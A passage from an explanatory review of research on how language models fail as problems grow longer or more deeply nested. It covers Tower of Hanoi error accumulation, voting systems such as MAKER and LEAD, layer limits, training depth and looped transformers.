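They also found that the p^N formula fits their data poorly, because errors within one answer are related. In their account, small inaccuracies arise in attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens, and add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the answer can drift. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

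accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares the two formulas for an imaginary model, with r chosen so that both give 50% at 693 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Constant 99.9% per move | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 72% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 27% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 2% |

Accumulating noise makes the fall look even more abrupt, with the model almost perfect at eight disks and usually wrong at ten. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

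Switching off randomness does not necessarily remove such errors. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most likely one. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but errors can still arise when the model's internal calculation drifts and it rates the wrong token as most likely.

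### Correcting errors one move at a time

If small errors cause the collapse, a system that catches them should be able to go much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built one called MAKER and used it to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It works as follows:

1. A program gives a language model the current position and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
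2. It repeats the request in separate calls and counts how often each answer comes back.
3. It throws out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too.
4. When one answer is k votes ahead of every other, the program accepts it and goes on to the next move.

If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right move is

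1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a million-move solution has essentially no chance of being error-free. A lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution for 20 disks. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough.

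MAKER's result came from a model working within a larger system. People decided how to divide the task, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed each position to the next call. The result shows that single moves in a very tall tower are easy for a language model, but not that any model can make a million correct moves in one answer.

Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. On towers of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most about 8% of the time at any step. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors at most steps, but at a few it was wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes only confirmed the mistake. A typical error was to leave one checker out of a long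 row of identical ones, much as models lose count of identical items in a list.

The hard steps also made the results irregular. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping in 100% of runs with 14 checkers a side, 0% with 15, 96% with 16 and 0% with 17. A search that stopped at the first failure would have missed the success at 16.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, handles hard steps by having the model look ahead. When the votes for a move are split, the program prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts the remaining sequences' votes for the current move. This helps because a step that is hard at the start of an answer can be easy in the middle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when prompted for it directly, 74% when it started one step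 earlier, and 100% when two steps earlier.

On puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%. It used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17.

### Which claims survived

The thresholds Apple reported were real for the models it tested. In early 2025, reasoning models that had to write out every move without tools usually failed by eight or nine disks, and other researchers found similar thresholds with different prompts and smaller output budgets. Results for newer models vary. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, again without tools. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi,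 but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it was among the best on several other puzzles.

That study repeats one of the disputed choices by keeping the output budget fixed as the puzzles grew and counting an unfinished answer as a collapse. Utsho and colleagues also assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But the p^N formula, which they also apply to the Tower of Hanoi, predicts an abrupt fall even for a model that follows the algorithm and makes occasional mistakes.

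The same problem undermines the broadest conclusion from the Apple study, that the collapse reveals a fundamental barrier to reasoning. A steep curve could come from a model that doesn't understand the procedure or from one that makes a mistake every few hundred moves. Raju and Netrapalli's experiment and the MAKER result both favour the second explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues were still right that a model can know an algorithm and fail to carry it out reliably, and Lawsen's short programs don't contradict that finding.

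Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible and that unfinished answers need to be distinguished from wrong ones. But the output budget explains failures only at 13 disks or more. Nobody has fully explained why the models wrote less as they approached their limits. Deliberate stopping is plausible for some models, but the early illegal moves show that it does not fully explain the failures.

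Giving a model tools changes what the test measures. Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write code for these puzzles, and a model that can also run its code does not need to track hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason, comparing the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Willison cared more about whether the models were useful, and found them more interesting with tools than without. A threshold measured without tools indicates how long a model can work accurately by itself, but it is a poor guide to which puzzles a user could solve with the model's help.

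The Apple paper's wording has also become milder. The abstract that Shojaee and colleagues published on the company's website ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised paper omits the words "crucial" and "true".

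## Why models with a fixed number of layers fail on deeper nesting

The models that attempted the Tower of Hanoi wrote out every move, so they had hundreds of chances to make small errors. A model that must answer in a single token has a different difficulty, because it has to fit all the dependent steps into one pass through its layers. Even so, the failure threshold follows the depth of the training problems more closely than the number of layers. Most experiments contradict the simple rule that this constraint suggests, which is that a model with six layers can handle six levels of nesting and no more.

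### How layers resolve nested operations

An ordinary program can evaluate a nested expression with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Postfix notation, which He used for all the test expressions, makes this easy to follow. It puts each operator after its inputs, so 1 OR ((1 AND 0) AND 1) becomes

1 1 0 AND 1 AND OR

The program reads from left to right, adding each number to the stack. At each operator it removes the inputs and adds the result:

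1. After the first three numbers, the stack holds 1, 1, 0.
2. AND replaces the last two with 0, which leaves 1, 0.
3. The next number makes it 1, 0, 1, and the second AND replaces the last two with 0. This leaves 1, 0 again.
4. OR replaces both with 1, which is the answer.

The stack can grow as tall as the nesting requires, and the program can take as many steps as it needs. A transformer has no stack and a fixed number of layers. It holds an array of numbers for each token, and each layer updates all the arrays at once, using attention to bring in information from other tokens. When a layer works out a value, other tokens can use it only from the next layer on. In He's explanation, the first layer works out "1 AND 0", the second uses the result in the other AND, and the third does the OR. Operations on the same level share a layer, so a longer expression needs more layers only if it is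 nested more deeply, with one more layer for each extra level.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers for grammars of limited depth, with a number of layers that grows in proportion to the depth. But a network doesn't have to use a separate layer for every level. Matching brackets, for example, takes the same few steps at any depth. Subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones gives the level at each position, and a closing bracket's partner is the most recent opening bracket on its level.

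Calculating a value also allows shortcuts. Suppose an expression starts with one digit and applies four operations in turn: NOT, AND 1, OR 0, NOT. The two in the middle leave any digit unchanged, and NOT flips it, so the sequence is flip, keep, keep, flip. A network can merge neighbouring operations before it knows the starting digit:

1. Flip then keep amounts to flip, and keep then flip also amounts to flip. This leaves flip, flip.
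2. Flip then flip amounts to keep, so the answer equals the starting digit.

Four levels of nesting take two rounds of merging, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this idea to prove that the number of passes through a block of layers can grow far more slowly than the depth. The construction needs many blank tokens as workspace. For unambiguous grammars, the number of blank tokens grows with the cube of the input length, so an input of 100 symbols needs on the order of a million. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a method.

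The number of layers limits which problems a transformer can solve. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve certain sequential problems at every length, but a number that grows with the logarithm of the length is. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that adding layers lets transformers with limited numerical precision solve more problems. In experiments on tasks with particular sequential dependencies, trained models needed close to the predicted number of layers.

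*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this ceiling as the amount of sequential computation a model can do without passing its results through something a person could read. Across open-weight models, the measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown little in recent years. It depends on the network's design, so ordinary fine-tuning does not change it. A trained model may still fail well below the ceiling.

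### He's experiments with Boolean expressions

He's GPT-2 models trained on expressions with at most five operators, so neither depth nor length exceeded five in training. The model had to answer 1 or 0 directly, and guessing would score about 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers, with dashes where there was no result:

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
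|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 67 | 74 | 70 | – |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 53 |

At depth 7 the model was close to guessing at every length. The average correlations He calculated from these scores are −0.92 between score and depth at a fixed length, and −0.21 between score and length at a fixed depth.

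The second figure understates the effect of length because the calculation starts at six operators and leaves out the steepest drop. At depth 5, going from five operators to seven lowered the model's score by 41 percentage points. Including the scores for five operators changes the correlation from −0.31 to −0.60 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth 5. Length had a large effect at the edge of the training range and a much smaller one beyond it.

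At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operators to 70% with seven. A shortage of layers doesn't explain this early drop. Even the smallest model in the paper had four layers, which should be enough for four levels of nesting, and the extra operators could share layers with the others.

To find out where in the network the evaluation happens, He applied the output layer to the internal state after each of a model's six layers, as if the model had to answer early. The correct answer is 1 in every case, and the table gives the reading for that answer. The expressions appear here with brackets.

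| Expression | Depth | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OR (0 AND 1) | 2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 OR ((1 AND 0) AND 1) | 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 OR (((NOT 0) AND 0) AND 1) | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 OR (((NOT (1 AND 0)) AND 0) AND 1) | 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

He concludes that deeper operations take place in later layers. Replacing the first 1 in the last expression with (1 OR 1), which adds an operator but no depth, hardly changed the readings, which supports his conclusion. But the answers at depths 3, 4 and 5 all settled at the same point, between the fourth and fifth layers. The examples are also flawed because they all have the form "1 OR something", so a model could answer 1 without evaluating the brackets. The readings indicate when the answer settled,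 but they are poor evidence that the model evaluated one level of nesting per layer.

The comparison of model sizes is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that the number of layers alone limits nesting depth. If each level needs its own layer, a 4-layer model should have trouble at depth 5, while an 8-layer model should cope up to depth 8. But the accuracy of the two sizes differed by at most one percentage point at every depth tested, up to depth 10.

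He takes this to mean that the models rely on surface patterns and that the transformer design itself is the obstacle. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because the models shared a training range as well as a design. Separating the effects of design and training range requires varying the number of layers and the training depth independently.

### The effect of training depth

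Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, ran that experiment. They trained small transformers with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers on sequences of nested brackets of eight types, and the models had to name the type that each closing bracket closed. Every sequence had 48 pairs of brackets and 194 tokens, whatever its depth, and counted as solved only if all 48 answers were right. Across 120 training runs, the greatest depth that a model solved at least half the time followed the training depth:

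| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

The table leaves out two configurations, both with two layers, that did not reliably learn their training depths. In the others, the number of layers made no systematic difference, and no model got more than four levels past its training depth. This fits poorly with the paper's theory, which assumes that resolving deeper nesting in one pass takes more layers. Brackets can be matched by counting, which takes only a few steps at any depth, so the task is a weak test of how many dependent calculations fit into a pass. Training did not teach these models a method that works at any depth, which the task is well suited to test.

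Other small models show the same pattern. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a transformer trained on at most one level of nesting. It was right on every flat input of length 1,000 but always failed on "((id))". After deeper examples were added to the training data, it handled up to seven levels but lost its ability to handle long inputs.

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in strings of nested parentheses, then tested it on two kinds of unusually long prefixes. One kind repeated a closed unit, "(a)(a)(a)", and so stayed shallow, while the other kept opening new levels. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were identical in both cases, so depth should not have mattered. The model's error stayed low on the shallow prefixes but grew with depth on the others. Putting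 other text before the nested part changed little, even when that text broke the rules of the grammar, so the error came from the unfinished levels themselves.

The correct prediction never changed, so the model did not need extra layers to calculate it. Schulz and colleagues suspect that a two-layer transformer with the right parameters could model this grammar to a very great depth, but that gradient descent, the usual training method, fails to find those parameters. *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures* supports this for a similar task. It derives a model by hand and proves that the model can complete a sequence of open parentheses at any depth, whereas transformers trained by gradient descent failed to do so.

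Schulz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 Instant, which answers without lengthy reasoning, on arithmetic. It solved all five long, flat expressions but only two of five expressions nested seven deep, although the flat ones contained more terms. With only five problems of each kind, a gap this large in favour of the flat ones would occur about 8% of the time even if both kinds were equally hard. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, solved every problem.

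More training data and larger models help somewhat. In *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a study of propositional logic, large models trained from scratch on many expressions of limited depth showed mild signs of extrapolating to deeper ones, but they did not learn compact methods that would have solved the problem perfectly.

### Working through one level at a time

A way around the layer limit is to resolve one level, put the result back into the expression and start again. He built a loop that does this with two small GPT-2 models:

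1. The *locator* reads the expression and marks the end of each operation whose inputs are all plain values.
2. A program cuts the text at the marks.
3. The *replacer* rewrites each piece, putting a value in place of the operation and copying everything else.
4. The program joins the pieces and repeats the process until one value remains.

The earlier example shrinks from 1 1 0 AND 1 AND OR to 1 0 1 AND OR, then to 1 0 OR, then to 1. Transformers have difficulty finding an operation anywhere in a text while copying the rest exactly, so He divided the work. A version that rewrote the whole expression without dividing the work fell to zero accuracy by depth 8.

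The loop declined more slowly than the single-pass model on all three tasks, which were Boolean expressions, truth tables and three-digit arithmetic. On Boolean expressions of depth 12, the loop scored 66.7%, still below an 80% pass mark, and the single-pass model scored 51.8%, which is close to guessing. If the loop solved some of these expressions and guessed the rest, it solved about a third. Part of the loss probably comes from errors in locating the operations. The position encoding He chose for the locator scored 96% on inputs of length 20. At that rate, all twelve rounds would succeed 61% of the time, although in practice the text gets shorter with each round.

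A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work over many steps, so its fixed number of layers matters much less, but each written step is another chance to make a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects in eleven open-weight language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt listed short Python functions that called one another, each adding 1, 2 or 3, and the models had to give the value of the outermost function. Comment lines kept the prompts equally long at every depth. The models could write no more than eight tokens, so they had to follow the chain without written steps. They scored 88% to 100% with one function, but none scored above 52% with four or above 15% with eight. Although these models have dozens of layers, the best of them stayed above 80% only up to depth 3.

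The team then had a program request one level at a time, starting with the innermost function, and insert each answer into the next prompt. At depth 8, eight of the models' scores rose to between 43% and 99%. One of these models, Mistral Small, still solved 70% of chains with 24 functions. If errors were spread evenly over the calls, a score of 43% at depth 8 would mean that each call succeeded 90% of the time, and 70% at depth 24 would mean 98.5%. Dividing a problem into steps helps only if the model is reliable on a single step. The other three models, all OLMo-2 models, gained almost nothing, scoring 4% to 6% at depth 8. At depth 2 they did slightly worse with separate calls than with one.

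The language models tested in *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* also struggled with highly nested logic, even when they could write long chains of reasoning and review their own work, because small errors carried through to the final answer. They could handle deeper nesting when a program took them through the expression's structure one part at a time, but the results were still imperfect.

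Written steps don't guarantee depth extrapolation either, since a model also has to learn to write them for deeper problems. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes an eight-layer transformer trained to output the value of every operation in expressions up to five levels deep. It got every value right in 99.6% of expressions at depth 5 but only 33% at depth 6. Deeper expressions contain more operations that can go wrong, but one extra level wouldn't cause such a large drop if the model were still following the same procedure. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), some models trained without written steps scored almost 100% within their training range and 0% on structures of unseen depth. Training on written reasoning almost always improved such results.

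### Raising the threshold through training

Wang and colleagues studied how far training can raise the threshold of a model that reasons in writing. They first tested six large models that had received no special training, using multiple-choice problems from their generator, ScaleLogic. The problems used the generator's richest logic, and random guessing would get 25% right. Each model received 30 problems at each tested depth, from 4 to 32, and could write up to 65,536 tokens per problem.

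The two models that don't reason at length failed first. GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) lasted longer, but their scores dropped markedly after depth 12. At depth 32, only Qwen3.5-397B still scored above chance.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and training strengthened the tendencies that led to correct answers. Training on depths of up to 8 raised its score on new problems in that range from 34% to 90% in 98 steps. Its average response also grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600.

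At depth 28, a trained 4B model scored 40%, and the only large model to match it was Qwen3.5-397B. The deepest training problems in this logic had 14 levels, so this was at least twice the model's training depth. The score is still low, because a model that guessed whenever it couldn't solve a problem would reach 40% by solving about one in five. The comparison with the large models is also rough, because the 95% interval for 12 correct answers out of 30 runs from 25% to 58%.

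The threshold rose with training but did not disappear. Models trained to depths of 12 and 14 both fell to chance at about three times their training depth. Reaching greater depths also took more training, by an amount that depended on the logic. If T is the number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy and D is the greatest depth in training, the results fit

T ∝ D^γ

For problems with only "if–then" rules, the exponent γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. With "and", "not", "or" and "for all" added, γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much training. On rules with "and", γ was 1.33 when training gradually raised the depth and 2.36 when it used only the deepest problems.

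Qwen3-4B has only 36 layers, but its written reasoning let it reach 90% accuracy after 80 steps on problems of up to 96 levels in the simplest logic.

When Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct written proofs, it scored 97% on new problems within the training range, higher than with reinforcement learning. But its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 56%.

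Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long reasoning problems are not fundamental to the transformer design and that better training could address them. Their evidence comes from models that are allowed to write out their steps, so it doesn't remove the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass. It is still a reason not to treat a measured threshold as a fixed property of a network's design, because training changed only Qwen3-4B's parameter values and kept its 36 layers.

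## Models that repeat their own layers

A looped model can gain depth without writing out steps, because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly:

h(t+1) = f(h(t))

where h(t) is the state after t passes and f is the block. Nothing in this rule fixes the number of passes, so an evaluator can raise it after training and see whether the model then solves deeper problems.

Reusing layers also makes stored facts easier to combine. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". An ordinary transformer looks up the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and his spouse, Yoko Ono, in its later ones. If the fact about Lennon's marriage is stored only in the early layers, the later ones can't use it. A looped model runs the same layers again, so the fact is still available on the second pass. However,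 Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 12-layer block used twice was worse at predicting text than an ordinary 24-layer model, though it scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3).

Some looped language models are fairly large. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro always runs its 48 layers four times, while Huginn has two ordinary layers, a block of four layers that repeats as many times as the user chooses, and then two more ordinary layers. But most of the evidence about using loops beyond their training range comes from models with only a few layers, trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. Kohli and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to large language models, which also have to handle varied wording, distracting information and far messier training data.

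### Task steps and network passes

The number of steps a task needs can differ from the number of passes the network makes. Each pass updates the state at every position in the text at once, so a model may complete several steps in one pass or spend several passes on one step. One of Kohli and colleagues' models, trained with exactly eight passes, learned to follow chains of 16 facts.

A stress test for a looped model therefore has two settings to raise:

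1. Train the model on problems with few steps, using few passes.
2. Add steps but keep the number of passes. A failure here may only mean that the model ran out of passes.
3. Add passes but keep the problems the same. A model that had the right answer should still have it, and any loss of accuracy is overthinking.
4. Add both, to find the deepest problems the model can solve with any number of passes.

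The result is a grid of scores rather than a single curve, so anyone reporting a failure threshold from it has to give the number of passes.

### What extra passes can add

Kohli and colleagues built a set of facts linking 200 entities through 10 relations. Each problem gave a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model had to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing any intermediate steps. The prompt didn't include the individual facts, so the model had to recall them from training. Training started with single facts and chains of two. Each time the model got 95% of unseen chains right, the team added chains one fact longer, and they stopped when the model could no longer reach 95%.

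The models repeated a block of four layers. Some made a fixed number of passes through the block during training, and one made a random number, from two to eight, on each batch of problems. When tested with the number of passes they had trained with, all of them struggled on chains longer than those in training. Extra passes helped only the models that had trained with more than four passes.

| Passes in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved with extra passes |
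|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 6, chains capped at 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 8, chains capped at 12 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 to 8 at random, chains capped at 12 | 12 | 19 |

In the capped runs, training with more passes helped even when the training problems were the same. Varying the number of passes brought no further gain on the same data, but it let the model learn longer chains, of more than 20 facts, so the model got further when there was no cap. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers never solved chains longer than those they were trained on.

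Extra passes eventually stopped helping. Kohli and colleagues tracked the margin between the model's scores for the correct entity and the strongest wrong one. In every model and at every chain length, the margin rose to a peak and then shrank with each further pass. Longer chains had lower peaks, so fewer passes beyond the peak were needed to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The margin shrank much more slowly in the model trained with varying numbers of passes, but going beyond 15 passes did not improve that model's results on chains longer than those in training.

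One remedy is to stop repeating the layers at the right moment. Stopping when the output hardly changed from one pass to the next often ended the process too early, because the output can stay nearly the same while the model's confidence is low. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring high confidence before stopping.

### How a correct answer gets lost

A wrong answer after many passes can have several causes. The model may never have computed the answer, may have computed it and then lost it, or may have kept it in a form that later passes can't use. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with a task whose correct intermediate results are known. The model received the rule table of a simple machine with four to eight states, then a series of 32 symbols, and had to give the machine's final state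 and output. In training it made as many passes as there were symbols.

The models got every problem right after 32 passes, 60.8% of the same problems right after 33, and 22.3% after 64. Guessing would score between 6% and 13%. Since the problems were the same each time, their difficulty can't explain the drop.

The models had computed the answers properly. The result for symbol n appeared on pass n, and the rest of the computation depended on it. When Zhou and colleagues copied the state at symbol 8 from one run into another, the second run continued exactly as the first would have. This worked in all 237 usable pairs of runs, in each of ten models.

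Training checked only the last symbol on the last pass, so it didn't teach the models to keep an answer once they had it. When training instead checked one randomly chosen symbol per problem, accuracy after 64 passes rose to 99.8%. Varying the number of passes during training also helped. Models that always made four extra passes in training scored 30.0% after 64 passes, while models that made between zero and eight extra, four on average, scored 85.6%.

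A model's state can contain a readable answer before the rest of the computation can use it. Zhou and colleagues tested models that retained their answers well by freezing the state at each symbol as soon as its answer appeared. Accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, but freezing each state four passes later did no harm. A program that saves time by stopping work on each position once its answer looks finished could therefore ruin the rest of the computation.

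### Two ways to follow a chain

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines the internals of small looped models to find what they reuse on longer problems and what eventually fails. Most of the analysis concerns chains of facts like those above. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens, enough for a starting entity and 11 relations.

They compared two existing designs. The *matched* model makes one pass per input token and receives the original input again on every pass. The *decoupled* model, which follows Kohli and colleagues, trains with two to eight passes regardless of the input's length and receives the input only once. The designs also differ in other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pass schedule.

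Suppose the input is "Ana, mother, employer, city", which asks for the city of Ana's mother's employer. The matched model keeps its running result at the position from which it will read the answer. That position holds the mother, then her employer, then the employer's city, as the model's attention moves along the list by one relation per pass. The decoupled model leaves each result at the relation that produced it, so the mother appears at "mother" and the employer at "employer". Each pass extends these results by one or two positions.

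Both methods continued beyond the training length. At step 14 of a longer chain, Liang and colleagues replaced the matched model's running result with one from another problem. In 95.2% of cases, the model applied the next relation from the original problem to the substituted entity, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

To work through a list in this way, the matched model has to tell the relation that is due from those it has already used. Liang and colleagues found the signal it relies on and tested it:

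1. They recorded the state of each relation on the pass when it was due and again two passes later, when the model had finished with it. They averaged the difference over positions 5 to 11, all inside the training range.
2. In inputs of length 20, they gave relation 14 its "finished" state on the pass when it was due. The model's accuracy on that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%, because it tended to skip the relation.
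3. They added the average difference to the "finished" state, and accuracy returned to 93.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 9.4%.

The signal the model learned on short inputs therefore also works at positions it never trained on. The researchers had caused the failure themselves, so the increase from 9.4% to 93.8% only returned the model to its normal level and does not show a fix for failure at depth.

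### What decays at great depth

The matched model solved 100% of problems at length 12, 70.3% at length 20 and 1.6% at length 30. If per-step retention were constant, the score at length 20 would imply about 58% at length 30, so retention must have fallen. Liang and colleagues traced much of the fall to the running result. The model got 84.0% of steps 12 to 19 right when problems ended at length 20, but only 5.5% when the same problems continued to length 30. The extra relations after those steps were the only difference, so the added length lowered accuracy before the model reached the added depth.

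Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 83.6% when the researchers copied the running result from the shorter run into the longer one just before each of these steps. This reverses a natural failure, but it has to be done one step at a time and requires a successful run of a shorter problem to copy from. The signal that marks the next relation also weakened, from 28.0 at position 11 to 9.1 at position 23 on the researchers' scale.

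The decoupled model lost accuracy at a similar rate. It solved 96.9% of chains with 11 relations, 40.6% with 19 and 3.1% with 29, even though Liang and colleagues picked the best number of passes for each length afterwards. On chains with 19 relations, raising the number of passes from 15 to 30 lowered its score from 40.6% to 23.4%. Its intermediate results also remained readable but became less usable, much as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Five passes after an entity first became readable, it was still readable in 96.9% of cases, but the average probability of the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038.

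Neither model showed a reliable way to repair a mistake. In one test at length 30, all 64 of the matched model's runs went wrong at some point. About a third later reached a correct intermediate entity, but none stayed on the right path to the end.

A small design change can greatly delay this loss of accuracy. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped models on Rule 30, a chaotic rule for updating a row of 64 black or white cells, with one pass per update and up to 12 updates. Plain loops stopped being accurate somewhere between 18 and 31 updates. Multiplying the carried state by 0.9 on each pass, with no other change, let the models reach 60 updates in all five training runs, because small errors died out instead of building up. Across six designs with some form of this decay in the carried state, 29 of 30 runs still got more than half the rows exactly right after 1,000 updates.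 A seventh design, which combined the decay with a gate on the updates, reached 60 in only two of five runs.

### Right answers without the steps

A model can score well on long chains without following them. In an early version of their experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 40 facts, and the models still did well at 80. The team then replaced parts of the internal state on a 60-fact problem to see which ones affected the answer, and only the last few relations mattered much. In that dataset a short ending could nearly determine the final entity, so the models had learned to guess from the ending. The team rebuilt the data so that no relation links two entities to the same one. Different starting points then never lead to the same place, so the model needs the whole chain. All the thresholds in the table above come from the rebuilt data.

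Arithmetic tasks can allow the same shortcut. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies the running number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 10 and the last two factors are 2 and 5. Starting from 3, the steps give 7 and then 36, which leaves 6. Starting from 4, they give 9 and then 46, which also leaves 6. Every starting number gives 6, so a model can ignore everything before the last two steps.

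Prime divisors don't allow this, as long as no factor is a multiple of the prime, and the models did much worse on them. The matched model extrapolated for all five composite divisors tested but only one of the three primes. The decoupled model extrapolated for four of the composites and none of the primes. With a divisor of 50, the matched model answered long problems correctly even though its early intermediate results were barely readable. Liang and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a shortcut, since a model may store a result in a form their method can't read. Evaluators can guard against such shortcuts by building depth tests from steps that never merge two different states into one.

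### Training runs that part ways

Training a neural network involves chance, because its starting parameters and the order of its data are random. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness affects looped models. They trained on problems shorter than 20 symbols and tested at lengths from 20 to 60, with 32 runs for binary addition and 18 for each of three other tasks. Runs with similar accuracy within the training range could differ greatly beyond it.

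The table compares models that made one pass per input symbol in training with models whose number of passes varied from that by up to five either way. "Best" is the average score on the longer problems when the researchers use the correct answers to choose the number of passes that scores highest. The spread is the standard deviation of that score between runs. "Actual" is the average score when the number of passes equals the input length.

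| Task | Passes in training | Best | Spread (points) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | fixed | 22.1% | 9.9 | 14.3% |
| Binary addition | varied | 30.9% | 5.9 | 29.6% |
| Nested brackets | fixed | 66.6% | 33.3 | 34.2% |
| Nested brackets | varied | 88.2% | 18.7 | 85.4% |
| Listing distinct symbols | fixed | 78.5% | 17.5 | 64.5% |
| Listing distinct symbols | varied | 73.2% | 9.3 | 68.8% |
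| Copying | fixed | 68.7% | 13.2 | 43.8% |
| Copying | varied | 55.9% | 8.5 | 54.4% |

On nested brackets with a fixed number of passes, accuracy averaged 67% with a spread of 33 points, so some runs must have solved most of the longer problems and others few. Holding either the starting parameters or the data order constant didn't remove the variation on binary addition. Ordinary transformers varied by less than one point on that task, but only because they all failed just beyond the training range.

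A depth result for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about its design, and judging the design takes several runs. Choosing the number of passes after seeing the answers can also raise a score substantially. In the table, the best score on nested brackets with fixed passes is nearly twice the actual one. An evaluator should settle the stopping rule before looking at the answers.

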